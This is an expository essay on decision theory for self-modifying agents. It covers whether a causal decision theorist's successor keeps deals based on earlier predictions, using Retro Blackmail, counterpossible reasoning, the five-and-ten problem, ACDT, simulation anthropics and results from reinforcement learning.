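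A successor may build further agents. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, all of these descendants keep the same dividing line, the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote code, because the 7am successor judges new designs by the 7am counterfactual. Suppose it builds another agent at noon. Moving the line to noon would lose deals with everyone who scanned the successor during the morning, and those losses count under the 7am counterfactual. Moving the line back to 5am would make the new agent sacrifice for parties whose conduct was already settled under that counterfactual. A CDT agent that first rewrites itself at noon, however, will draw the line at noon.

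Logical decision theorists find this cutoff arbitrary. Arbital describes the moment of creation as having "magical significance" for the successor, and compares the arrangement to a theory of evidence that works normally except that everyone must believe whatever Fred from accounting says. A causal theorist can answer that the parent's influence began at 7am, and that an agent concerned only with its influence ought to care when that influence began. This is a good defence of the parent's choice, but it helps the successor less, because at 9am the successor can affect neither the 6am scan nor the 8am one. If it treats the two scans differently, it does so because its parent built it that way, not because of anything in its own causal situation.

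### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case to show how much the older deals can matter. An AI system has become wealthy, and an honest researcher can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once the virus is out, it can be deactivated only if the system pays $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

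The researcher makes his forecast from the agent's original source code. After he gets the code, but before he decides about the virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. The researcher knows this, so he has to work out from the original code whether the agent would install the patch.

If the original code leads the agent to take the patch, the researcher can tell, and he leaves the agent alone. A CDT agent still declines the patch, even though taking it looks like the obvious choice. It reasons that the researcher is predicting the behavior of another instance of itself, which starts from the old code, and that its own choice doesn't affect what that instance does. If the instance takes the patch, no virus will come and the agent doesn't need the patch. If the instance declines, the virus will come, and a patched agent will lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

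| | Predicted instance takes the patch | Predicted instance declines |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| Agent declines | $0 | −$100 million |

Let q be the agent's credence that the predicted instance takes the patch. By the agent's reckoning, the patch has an expected cost of

$50 million × (1 − q).

This is never negative, so the patch never looks like an improvement. The formula also explains why the agent might pay $49 million to avoid the patch, as Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote. If the agent is certain that the predicted instance will decline, q is zero and the patch costs the full $50 million, so paying $49 million to avoid it leaves the agent $1 million better off. At q = 0.5, the agent would pay up to $25 million.

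An agent that understands its own reasoning should settle on a low q, because the predicted instance is a CDT agent, and a CDT agent declines the patch at every q below 1. The patch costs nothing only at q = 1, where the agent is indifferent. An LDT agent's calculation is simpler because it treats the two decisions about the patch as one. It would lose $100 million by declining and nothing by accepting, so it would pay up to $100 million for the patch.

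The CDT agent would also pay up to $100 million for the patch if it expected the researcher to read the patched code, because taking the patch would then cause the researcher to leave it alone. So the same patch can be worth plus $100 million or minus $50 million to the same agent, depending on which version of the code the researcher reads. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent would refuse the patch even if it were offered before the researcher obtained the original code, since the patch can't change the original code.

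An agent that chooses whole policies can still pay a blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless variant of CDT that refuses to pay a blackmailer who has read its current code, even after the virus is released. But it pays in Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer has read its old code, because it compares policies by their causal effects and no policy it could adopt affects that code. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent needs logical counterfactuals as well as policies.

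This case probably won't change the minds of committed two-boxers. They think the researcher's forecast is as settled as the contents of the boxes, and that an agent that gives in has made the best of a bad situation. But the case shows that replacing itself doesn't protect a CDT agent from everyone who might exploit it. Soares and Fallenstein warn that anybody with the original source code can put the agent in this position. If the agent is software, that could include its developers and anyone who has stolen a backup.

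The blackmailer does need to forecast well, because he loses $150 million if the agent refuses and gains $100 million if it pays. Even if he didn't mind risk, he would have to be more than 60% sure of payment. Using an agent's old code to predict what it will become is usually harder than reading the code it runs now. But a CDT agent is easy to predict here, because it declines the patch whenever it has any doubt about what the predicted instance will do.

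### Causes and dates

People often say that the successor keeps only deals that start in the future. Soares and Fallenstein similarly say that it does well in Newcomblike problems that began after t and badly in those that began before. But it is not obvious when a deal begins. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher decides, releases the virus and demands the money after the agent has had its chance to install the patch, yet the successor still pays. Soares and Fallenstein treat the problem as an old one because it began in the agent's "causal past", when the original code came into existence.

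What matters is whether the modification causes the other party's conduct. Suppose that keeping a deal costs the successor c, and that the other party's part in it is worth b. Let δ be the probability that the other party does its part if the parent builds a successor that keeps the deal, minus the probability that it does so if the parent builds one that doesn't. The parent works out both probabilities with the "do" operation. It then builds a successor that keeps the deal if

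bδ > c.

This has the same form as the calculation for the two buttons, where δ has to be above 0.1. The parent does the calculation before sending the successor in, when δ may be above zero even on causal reasoning. The table gives δ for five kinds of partner, assuming that each forecasts correctly 80% of the time from whatever information it uses, and presses only if it expects the successor to press.

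| What the partner relies on | When the partner acts | δ | Does the successor press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan of the successor | After t | 0.6 | Yes |
| A scan of the parent | Before t | 0 | No |
| An old snapshot of the parent | After t | 0 | No |
| Its own reasoning, out of causal contact | No agreed order | 0 | No |
| The parent's old code, plus a look at the successor with probability v | After t | 0.6v | If v is above about 0.17 |

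A rule based on dates gives the right answer for a partner that scans the successor, and for one that scanned the parent and acted before t. The modification can't have caused anything that happened before it. But a partner may act after the modification without responding to it.

One example is the partner with the old snapshot of the parent. A year after t, it uses the snapshot to predict what the parent has become, then decides whether to press. Even if its prediction is accurate, its decision doesn't depend on what the parent actually builds at t, because the snapshot would be the same whatever the parent built. The parent therefore builds a successor that won't press for this partner. The partner can usually foresee this, so it doesn't press either, and each misses a gain of $9.

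The same distinction applies to copies. The successor cooperates with a clone made from itself at noon, because the modification has shaped that clone. It defects against a clone made at noon from a 6am backup, although this clone is just as new. The phrase "cloned after 7am" is therefore accurate only if it means cloned from the agent as it was after 7am.

A partner out of causal contact can't press a button that pays the successor, so its side of the deal has to be something that happens where the partner is and that the parent values. Dates can't determine whether the replacement keeps such a deal, because light could not travel between the partner's action and the modification, and physics gives no agreed order for events that far apart. The causal rule still gives an answer. The modification can't affect the partner, so δ is zero and a CDT parent leaves the deal out, however well each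 party understands the other.

A partner that has the old code may also look at the successor. If it looks, its conduct depends on what it sees, and if it doesn't, its conduct depends on the old file. A one-in-six chance of a look is enough for the parent to want a successor that presses, provided that the look could change the partner's mind. If the partner trusts the old file completely, nothing it sees will make a difference, so δ is zero again. But if it would hold back after seeing something unexpected, the modification affects its conduct even if what it sees always matches the file in practice, because the parent considers what would have happened if it had built a different successor. In Retro Blackmail, the CDT agent would take the patch if it thought the researcher was sure to check its current code before releasing the virus.

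None of this requires a special rule about time. Demski's *Understanding Trust* uses a formalism for self-modifying agents that doesn't explicitly represent time or causality. Whether an agent's modifications affect only its future depends on the particular decision problem. Similarly, the limit on which deals a CDT parent's successor will keep depends on the parent's counterfactuals and on who responds to what. A parent that treats its choice as evidence sets a different limit, and parents with other counterfactuals may too.

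### Why the parent doesn't build a full LDT agent

In online discussions, people have objected that a CDT agent has no reason to build an awkward hybrid like son-of-CDT. In one version of the objection, a CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can stay in charge, hand over to son-of-CDT, or hand over to a full LDT agent. The objectors argue that the LDT agent would make the most paperclips because it would do better in every Newcomblike problem, including those that rest on old scans. Since CDT agents choose actions for their effects, they conclude that the parent would build the LDT agent.

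The parent doesn't regard the LDT successor's extra wealth as an effect of choosing that successor. Both successors take one box when the predictor scans them after t, so they do equally well. When the predictor scanned the parent before t, the LDT successor still takes one box and son-of-CDT takes both. The parent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, so it concludes that the LDT successor gives up $1,000 for nothing in every such game.

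A CDT agent that ignores its influence on old forecasts when it chooses between boxes will also ignore it when it chooses between designs for its successor. This answers another version of the objection, that the agent should rewrite itself at 7:00 into something the predictor will reward, because a predictor that scans it at 6:59 can foresee the rewrite. An agent that gave weight to this argument would already be an LDT agent, and it would take one box without any rewriting.

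The objection succeeds if the predictor has to scan each new agent, because the parent can then cause the box to be full by building a one-boxer. But the prediction is then based on a scan of the successor, so son-of-CDT would also take one box.

A CDT parent could still build a full LDT agent, because the exception for old scans takes effort to write and may not be worth much. If the parent sees a 1% chance of one Newcomb game based on an old scan, the exception is worth $10. The stakes are higher in Retro Blackmail, where a 1% chance of the game, with q near zero, makes the exception worth $500,000.

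The exception might also drive away future partners. Suppose they can read the successor's code but can't check which correlations it will classify as old, and they deal only with agents that keep every deal. The successor would then lose new deals because of the exception, and a causal parent would leave the exception out if those deals were worth more than the savings. The parent would then have ordinary causal reasons to build an agent that keeps old deals too.

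### When the successor can't date the scan

So far, the successor has known whether the other party studied it or its parent, but often it won't. The following calculation uses the same figures as before, but it doesn't come from any of the works discussed here.

Let p be the probability that the predictor scanned the successor after t, so that 1 − p is the probability that it scanned the parent before t. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and nothing in front of the boxes tells the successor which kind of scan took place. Leaving the transparent box behind costs $1,000 in either case. If the scan came after t, building a one-boxer adds $980,000 to the expected contents of the opaque box. If it came before, the parent counts no benefit. One-boxing therefore adds

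$980,000p − $1,000,

which is positive when p is above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%.

This threshold is low. Suppose the agent modified itself yesterday and knows only that the predictor used a scan from the past year, with every day equally likely. The chance that the scan came after the modification is 1 in 365, or about 0.27%, and one-boxing is worth about $1,685 more than two-boxing. If the scan could have come from any day in the past ten years, the chance falls to about 0.03%, so the parent prefers a replacement that two-boxes.

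Uncertainty about dates can therefore make the successor keep some older deals. Suppose the predictor used an eleven-month-old scan. From that scan, the predictor can work out that the parent would build a successor unable to date scans, and that such a successor takes one box. So the predictor fills the box, and the successor collects a million dollars from a deal that its parent saw no reason to keep. The parent had counted this case as a $1,000 loss.

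The parent would even pay to give its successor a reliable record of when each scan took place, so that the successor could take one box for new scans and both boxes for old ones. The parent calculates that the record saves $1,000 whenever the scan is old, which makes it worth about $997 in the one-year example. But a predictor with an old scan would foresee the record and usually leave the box empty. In games based on old scans, an agent that bought the record would average $11,000, compared with $990,000 for one that didn't.

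The threshold is much higher in some other games. Let G be what the successor gains by keeping the deal if the other party has studied the successor, and let L be what it loses by keeping the deal if the other party relies on the parent's old code. The parent wants the deal kept if p exceeds L/(L + G).

| Problem | G | L | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accurate predictor | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
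| Two buttons, perfect forecaster | $9 | $1 | 10% |
| The virus blackmail, perfect forecaster and q = 0 | $100 million | $50 million | 33% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | 1 point | 1 point | 50% |

In Newcomb's problem, the prize is so large compared with the sacrifice that a slight chance of a recent scan is enough for the successor to keep the deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the successor has to think it more likely than not that the copy comes from its own code. So uncertainty about dates preserves older deals mainly where the sacrifice is small compared with the possible gain.

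In the blackmail case, a perfect forecaster who had studied a successor that refuses to pay would never have released the virus. If such a successor finds the virus running, it can infer that the researcher relied on the old code, and that paying would now save $50 million. The parent needs the successor to stick to its policy of refusing even then, despite the evidence that the policy does it no good on this occasion. If the successor would pay after drawing this inference, a researcher who studied it would foresee the payment and release the virus.

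Yudkowsky discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem, in which the order of events is also unknown. The predictor either has already filled the opaque box, based on a forecast, or will fill it after seeing what the agent takes. It does each about half the time. A second predictor, which has never been wrong, then announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will take only the opaque box and the first predictor has already moved.

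A CDT agent standing at the boxes can't settle on a choice. If it expects to take both boxes, it concludes that the contents will depend on its choice, so it should take only one. But if it expects to take one, it concludes that the contents are already settled, so it should take both. A CDT parent avoids this problem if it can choose its successor's design before either predictor has examined it. A one-boxing successor gets the million whether the first predictor forecasts its choice or watches it, and a two-boxing successor gets $1,000 either way, so the parent builds a one-boxer. If the predictors made their forecasts from the parent's old code, however, the parent faces the same problem when it chooses a design.

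## Whether better counterfactual reasoning brings in older deals

The informal claim is about an agent that is good at computing counterfactuals, which raises the question of whether an even better one would also keep older deals. An agent can improve by becoming more accurate about what its acts cause, or by starting to use another kind of counterfactual, in which changing a procedure also changes forecasts of it. The two are easy to confuse because both look like better reasoning.

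Suppose the agent that can rewrite itself at 7am has a flawless causal model. It knows that the predictor based her forecast on a 6am scan, how she reads scans, and what she has put in the opaque box. It still builds a successor that takes both boxes, because the model correctly implies that nothing it does at 7am will change her forecast.

A less accurate agent could do better. If it mistakenly believed there was a 1% chance that its rewrite would alter the stored scan, it would expect building a one-boxer to gain it 1% of $980,000, or $9,800, and cost it $1,000. The predictor would foresee this mistake from the scan and fill the box. Correcting the mistake would cost the agent about $979,000 on average.

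Accuracy does help with newer deals. The party in the other room might learn about the successor indirectly, perhaps from an inspector who tested it, and a parent with a crude model could miss the connection. With a better model, the parent might raise its estimate of its influence on the other party from 5 percentage points to 60, enough to make pressing the button worthwhile.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention an extreme case in which the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth. A commitment to one-boxing made after the birth has no effect on the prediction, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes. If someone imagined choosing the agent's genes before the birth, CDT would favour genes for one-boxing. CDT's recommendation depends on the date from which the choice is considered, and no amount of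 knowledge acquired after the birth would make it recommend one-boxing from then on.

More detail can also make a causal model harder to use. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT needs a graph with a single node for the agent's act, but an accurate description of a computer contains only transistors and their states. If the agent runs on several machines, it may be unclear where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

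An LDT agent takes one box even if the scan is from 6am. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators. Both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines that sum coming out differently should imagine both displays changing. Likewise, an agent following functional decision theory imagines its decision function having the same output in yesterday's forecast as it has today. This reasoning doesn't depend on when the scan was made, so the agent keeps older deals without rewriting itself.

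Better counterfactual reasoning doesn't explain why an agent would start keeping older deals. An LDT agent keeps them because it started out with LDT counterfactuals, which a CDT agent would need a reason to adopt. Skill does matter among LDT agents, because they have to recognise who is running or predicting their decision procedure, and they will miss any deal that depends on a connection they fail to see.

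### How to suppose that a program does something else

A fixed program has only one output for a given input. Asking what would happen if it had another output means supposing something mathematically impossible, and philosophers call such conditionals "counterpossibles". Some seem sensible. For example, it seems right that if every problem whose answer is easy to check were also easy to solve, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This would still seem right after someone had proved that some of these problems are hard to solve. But in classical logic a falsehood implies everything, so the same supposition would also imply that the encryption is fine. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, examine two attempts to give an agent a more useful way to evaluate counterpossibles.

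One way to improve counterfactual reasoning is to extend the graphs that CDT uses by adding a node for the agent's decision procedure, with arrows to every act and forecast that depends on it. The agent sets this node to each possible output in turn, works out what follows in the rest of the graph, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, both players' acts depend on the same node, so the agent cooperates.

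Drawing the graph is the hard part, because somebody has to separate the procedure from the hardware that runs it and recognise the same procedure when it is disguised or written in another programming language. The graph also has to link procedures that are correlated but not identical. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If its graph linked only exact copies, it would treat this opponent as independent and defect.

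Other procedures may correlate with the agent's procedure without mentioning it. For example, an opponent might rely on a rough idea of how such agents usually behave. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for how changing one mathematical fact should alter the others. Without such a rule, whoever draws the graph has to judge which deals are available.

The alternative is to let the agent search for proofs. It has a description of its own program, A, and of its environment, E, which contains the agent. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it tries each possible output a and looks for a proof, from the standard axioms for whole numbers, that if A's output is a, then E's outcome is o. It outputs the a in the first proof it finds.

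Against an exact copy, the agent first looks for a way to score 3 and finds none, because the copy's act always matches its own. It then looks for a way to score 2, finds a proof that cooperating achieves this, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because the proof establishes this. An agent using the same search refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail, even if it never gets a chance to modify itself.

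Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a definition of a good choice, since no real program could always tell whether a proof exists. The definition doesn't work in an environment with real randomness, where no act has a provable outcome, and the axioms may be too weak if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

Greater predictive power can be a disadvantage. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent predicts very well writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing.

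### The five-and-ten problem

Proof search can also go wrong when the choice is trivial. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Let A be what it takes and U the amount it receives, so U is 5 if A is 5, and 10 if A is 10. The agent knows its own code and has unlimited time. It looks for proofs of statements of the form

(if A = 5, then U = x) and (if A = 10, then U = y).

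If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now let S be the statement

(if A = 5, then U = 5) and (if A = 10, then U = 0).

The second half looks plainly wrong, yet the agent can prove S.

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. Since A is 5 and U is 5, the first half of S is true.
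3. Since A is not 10, the second half is true as well. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true whatever follows it.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The axioms are strong enough to establish this, because the argument uses only the agent's code and the rules of the game.
5. A result called Löb's theorem says that if the axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they can prove S itself. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

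Every statement in the proof is true. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that it would get nothing by taking it, and this is true only because the agent doesn't take it. The same thing could happen with an acausal deal. An agent might prove that the other party would break the deal if the agent kept it, and refuse for that reason. What it proved would then be true only because it refused.

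The order of the search can prevent this. An agent that starts with the best outcome looks for a way to get $10, and it can immediately prove from the rules that taking the $10 note yields $10. Only a proof that taking the $5 note yields $10 could mislead it. Since the $5 note is worth only $5, that statement could be true only if the agent didn't take it. But the agent would act on the proof by taking the $5 note, so it would have proved something false from its axioms. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with a general argument of this kind, which covers an agent that uses the search to evaluate its own options.

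It doesn't cover using the search to evaluate some other program. Suppose a program always outputs Low, which is worth 1, though Medium would have been worth 2 and High 3. The axioms can prove that the program doesn't output Medium, so they can also prove that if it does, the outcome is 3. A search that considers Medium before High therefore recommends Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program should have chosen, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

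Replacing proofs with probabilities brings back a problem with EDT. If the agent is certain that it won't take some option, its expected utility conditional on taking that option is undefined. If it is only nearly certain, taking the option may be evidence that something odd has happened. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent will take the best option only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. Given that it takes that option, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot for a reset, so the best option looks bad.

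Logicians have other ways to stop impossible suppositions from implying everything. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, start with Thomas Hobbes's attempt to square the circle, which is impossible. The usual theories of conditionals imply that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but also that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Huang and Wen add worlds where the laws of logic fail, and distinguish them from impossible worlds where those laws still hold, such as one where gold has atomic number 50. A "selection function" picks out the worlds that matter for each supposition. In the stronger of their two systems, it must pick at least one, so an impossible supposition no longer makes every conclusion true.

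Their rules limit the selection function but don't fully determine it. To apply this logic to the five-and-ten problem, someone would have to say which worlds count as those where the agent takes the $10. For Newcomb's problem, they would also have to say whether the forecast changes in the selected worlds, a question Soares and Fallenstein could not settle with graphs.

### Acquiring logical counterfactuals by self-modification

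In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Demski (2015) argues informally that the correct kind of logical counterfactual is the kind that an agent without it would modify itself to have. If he is right, a good enough reasoner might acquire logical counterfactuals without anyone supplying them.

His example involves Sandy, who bets with a predictor called Omega on distant digits of pi that neither can work out in advance. Nobody can force Sandy to pay if she loses, but Omega can foresee whether she would, so it offers bets only if she would. If she wins $110 when a digit is even and owes $100 when it is odd, each bet is worth $5 to her on average.

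Sandy chooses whole policies from an earlier standpoint, but she doesn't use logical counterfactuals. If the bet were on an ordinary coin, she would pay after losing, because her policy still takes into account the case where the coin landed the other way. If the bet is on a digit of pi, she rules out the even case as impossible once she learns that the digit is odd. She would then see paying as only a loss of $100, so she would refuse. Omega foresees this and never offers her the bet. Sandy therefore has a reason to become an agent that keeps giving weight to the impossible case.

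Demski raises two objections himself. The first is that he hasn't described Sandy's procedure precisely enough to show that she would refuse. The second is that Omega already uses some notion of counterfactual to work out what she would do, so it may be forcing its own notion on her. He thinks a more general approach can answer both. The agent would treat each discovery that something is inconsistent as an observation, and would decide in advance how to respond to every discovery it might make, including those that turn out to be impossible. He leaves the formal details for later.

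Even if this works, it doesn't lead an agent that starts out reasoning causally to keep older deals. Sandy's bets are all in the future, and changing herself causes Omega to offer them. If Omega were deciding from an old copy of her code, a causal reasoner would see no benefit in changing herself. She could adopt logical counterfactuals for future bets and still make an exception for old forecasts, as son-of-CDT does.

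### Learning the connection from experience

Stuart Armstrong's *ACDT* describes an agent that might get past the limit by learning. Like a CDT agent, it cuts the arrows into its decision. It then considers adding arrows from the decision to every other node in the graph, including events in the past. It uses its experience to find out which graph predicts best, and chooses by ordinary causal reasoning on that graph.

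If the agent has played Newcomb's problem several times and tried both options, it will have seen that the opaque box is usually full when it takes one box and usually empty when it takes two. A graph with an arrow from the decision to the forecast fits these results better than a graph without one, so the agent takes one box. It doesn't need to know whether the arrow represents time travel or a clever predictor. The timing of the predictor's scan doesn't affect its choice either, so it will keep older deals of this sort.

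An agent that draws arrows so freely will sometimes consider wrong ones. In Armstrong's example, a predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money, and refusing to pay would be evidence of termites. The agent might at first suspect that its decision affects the termites. With enough experience of similar cases, it would find that this arrow doesn't improve its predictions and would refuse to pay.

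What the agent learns depends on what the predictor forecasts. Suppose she forecasts only the probability that the agent takes one box, and fills the box with that probability. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would find the box full half the time whichever option it took, so it would see no connection between its choice and the box's contents. It would discover a connection only by comparing periods in which it had different probabilities of taking one box.

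Armstrong also expects trouble with purely acausal trade, because the agent never finds out whether the other party did its part or even exists. He compares it to a Newcomb's problem in which the money goes to a charity that may not exist and the player never sees the result. The agent would first have to get used to ordinary predictors and then apply what it learned to cases it can never check, and whether it does so depends on how it generalises.

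This is a real exception to the limit, but it doesn't come from greater skill at causal counterfactuals. Armstrong's agent can draw causal arrows to the past because its designer allowed it to. A CDT parent would have no reason to build such an agent for the sake of forecasts others have already made.

### Being inside the forecast

Another approach keeps the causal counterfactual but changes what the agent believes about its own situation. If the predictor forecasts by running a detailed simulation of the agent, the agent facing the boxes can't be sure it isn't the simulated one. Cooper and colleagues trace this suggestion to several writers, including Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal.

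Suppose the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to being in the simulation. If it is, then taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it isn't, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

That is half of the $999,000 advantage that an LDT agent would calculate, because the LDT agent counts both effects, while this agent thinks it can produce only one of them. One-boxing comes out ahead as long as the agent's credence that it is in the simulation is above about 0.1%.

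The same reasoning can apply to a parent choosing a successor. The predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent it scanned at 6am, through the 7am rewrite and on to the choice of boxes. An agent deciding at 7am what to build could then be the simulated one, so building a one-boxer could cause the predictor to fill the box. A CDT parent would then have a causal reason to keep an older deal.

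The argument depends on the simulated agent caring about money that it will never receive. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to being in the simulation. If it cared only about its own winnings, one-boxing would gain it nothing in the simulation and cost it $1,000 in reality, for an average loss of $500. It should take one box if it values a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent. An agent whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips already cares enough, since its simulated copy also wants real paperclips. Cooper and colleagues include this concern in their model by having every copy judge outcomes by the same utility function.

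It also depends on how the predictor works. If she reads genes or relies on statistics about similar agents, there may be no simulation for the agent to be in. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the forecast anyway, on the grounds that anything certain to act exactly as it does should count as a copy. But the original worry was that the agent couldn't tell whether it was real or simulated, and acting identically doesn't guarantee that, since twins who reason identically could still tell which one they were if their shoes were different colours.

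If the predictor is unreliable, there is also a question of what credence the agent should give to being simulated. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random if it lands heads, and runs a simulation if it lands tails, which makes her right 75% of the time. Some philosophers would say the credence should be 1/4, and others would say 1/3. One-boxing is better by $249,250 at 1/4 and by about $332,667 at 1/3, so the dispute doesn't affect the choice here.

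Cooper and colleagues examine how far the approach extends by asking when a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about where it is can endorse the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. They judge "best" evidentially, treating the adoption of a policy as evidence about what everyone else does. Their test is whether the policy is "ratifiable", meaning that an agent that expects to follow it finds, by causal reasoning, that no other act would do better.

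They prove that suitable beliefs exist whenever the behaviour of the other parties varies smoothly with the agent's policy, though these beliefs may involve simulations that nobody is running. The approach can fail when that behaviour jumps suddenly, as it would if a predictor filled the box only for agents absolutely certain to take one box. For at least one problem of this general kind, no reasonable theory about where the agent might be lets CDT endorse the best policy. They call a theory reasonable if it has the agent give some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

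Even when the approach works, the agent may also endorse bad policies. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her behaviour depends on Dorothea's as if, each time, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually did what most of them did. Dorothea therefore has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations.

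| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% | 2.19 | Yes |
| 100% | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, but so is the worst possible policy, which is to cooperate about 36% of the time. Dorothea therefore may not arrive at the best policy, even though she could endorse it.

### Whether understanding the theory is enough

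In the online discussion that produced the informal claim, some people argued that LDT is instrumentally convergent, meaning useful for almost any goal. They expected any AI to have learned about LDT by the time it became superintelligent, and saw no reason for it to go on using CDT. The reply was that an AI could learn about LDT without following it.

The reply is good because a CDT agent isn't missing any facts. It can agree that one-boxers end up richer, predict exactly what an LDT agent would do, and explain why. None of this gives it a causal reason to switch decision theories for the sake of predictions that were already made.

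An agent can consider many possible worlds and still use CDT, although others suggested that considering them turns CDT into LDT. They argued that a superintelligence would surely consider many worlds, since quantum physics may describe a branching universe. A CDT agent can include every branch in its causal model and hold the old scan fixed in each. The branches differ in how physical events turn out, but in none of them does the same program give a different output for the same input.

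Somebody also asked how a CDT agent would behave in a universe with time loops, where an act might cause an earlier forecast. CDT itself would then recommend keeping some older deals, but we don't seem to live in such a universe. The sceptic in this exchange granted that there could be highly effective agents that use LDT reasoning and approve of doing so. The disagreement was about whether agents would turn out this way without anybody designing them to.

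Soares and Fallenstein ask whether programmers could leave an intelligent system to repair its own decision theory. They think the system would get better at pursuing its current optimization target, but would not tend to change the kind of counterfactual built into it by default. Programmers could instead tell it to work out which decision theory people would choose after longer reflection, but they would then have to trust it to make that decision well using the theory it already had.

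### What learning from reward leads to

Agents could acquire a decision theory through training rather than argument. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) studies what a common type of training, value-based reinforcement learning, would produce. In this type of training, an agent estimates how much reward each act brings. It usually picks the act with the highest estimate, occasionally tries others, and updates its estimates as it goes.

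Bell and colleagues study environments that respond to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it acts, as well as to the act itself. One of their examples is self-driving cars. If a car drove carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers didn't know which, the results might favour careful driving. Once other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they can cut in front of these cars more often, and careful driving works less well.

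In their version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box equals the probability that the agent takes only that box. The opaque box is worth 10 if full, and the transparent box is worth 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward when it takes one box | Average reward when it takes two | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
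| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is to always take one box. But whatever its policy, the agent gets 5 more when it takes both. An agent that nearly always one-boxed would sometimes try two-boxing, receive about 15 instead of 10, and raise its estimate of what two-boxing earns. It would then two-box more often, and the predictor would fill the box less often. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5.

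Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If such an agent settles on a policy, its estimates become accurate, and it ends up almost always choosing the act with the highest estimate, then the policy must be ratifiable. But the agent may never settle. In a problem where Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to choose, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that almost always chooses the act with the highest estimate can't do that, so it keeps switching between the cities.

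This counts against the idea that capable agents keep acausal deals by default, even deals that a CDT parent would want its successor to keep. The predictor here responds to the agent's current policy, so a parent choosing that policy would have an ordinary causal reason to build a one-boxer. The learner misses this reason because it assigns values to acts and never compares whole policies.

The result is narrow, however. If the predictor forecasts each act directly, with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way she fails to predict, the agent learns that one-boxing earns more and takes one box. An agent that stops exploring early may also settle on one-boxing, because it no longer collects the evidence that would change its choice. And the theorem only describes how repeated rewards change a table of estimates, not what a trained system might conclude if it could reason about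 its own design and build a successor.

Bell and colleagues also leave open how other kinds of learner behave, including those that adjust their policy directly and those that plan with a model of the world. They cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. These learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. A designer can therefore change which deals a learner keeps by changing what it assigns values to.

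## Successors chosen by an agent that treats its choices as evidence

An EDT agent can have a reason to replace itself, even though it already cooperates with its copy and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Whether it keeps a deal depends on how closely its choice correlates with the other party's, and correlations change as agents learn. Two agents that think alike today may think differently after a year of separate experience, and by then each may think more like some other agent. An EDT parent therefore has to decide whether its successor should help the agents that correlate with the parent now or those that will correlate with the successor later.

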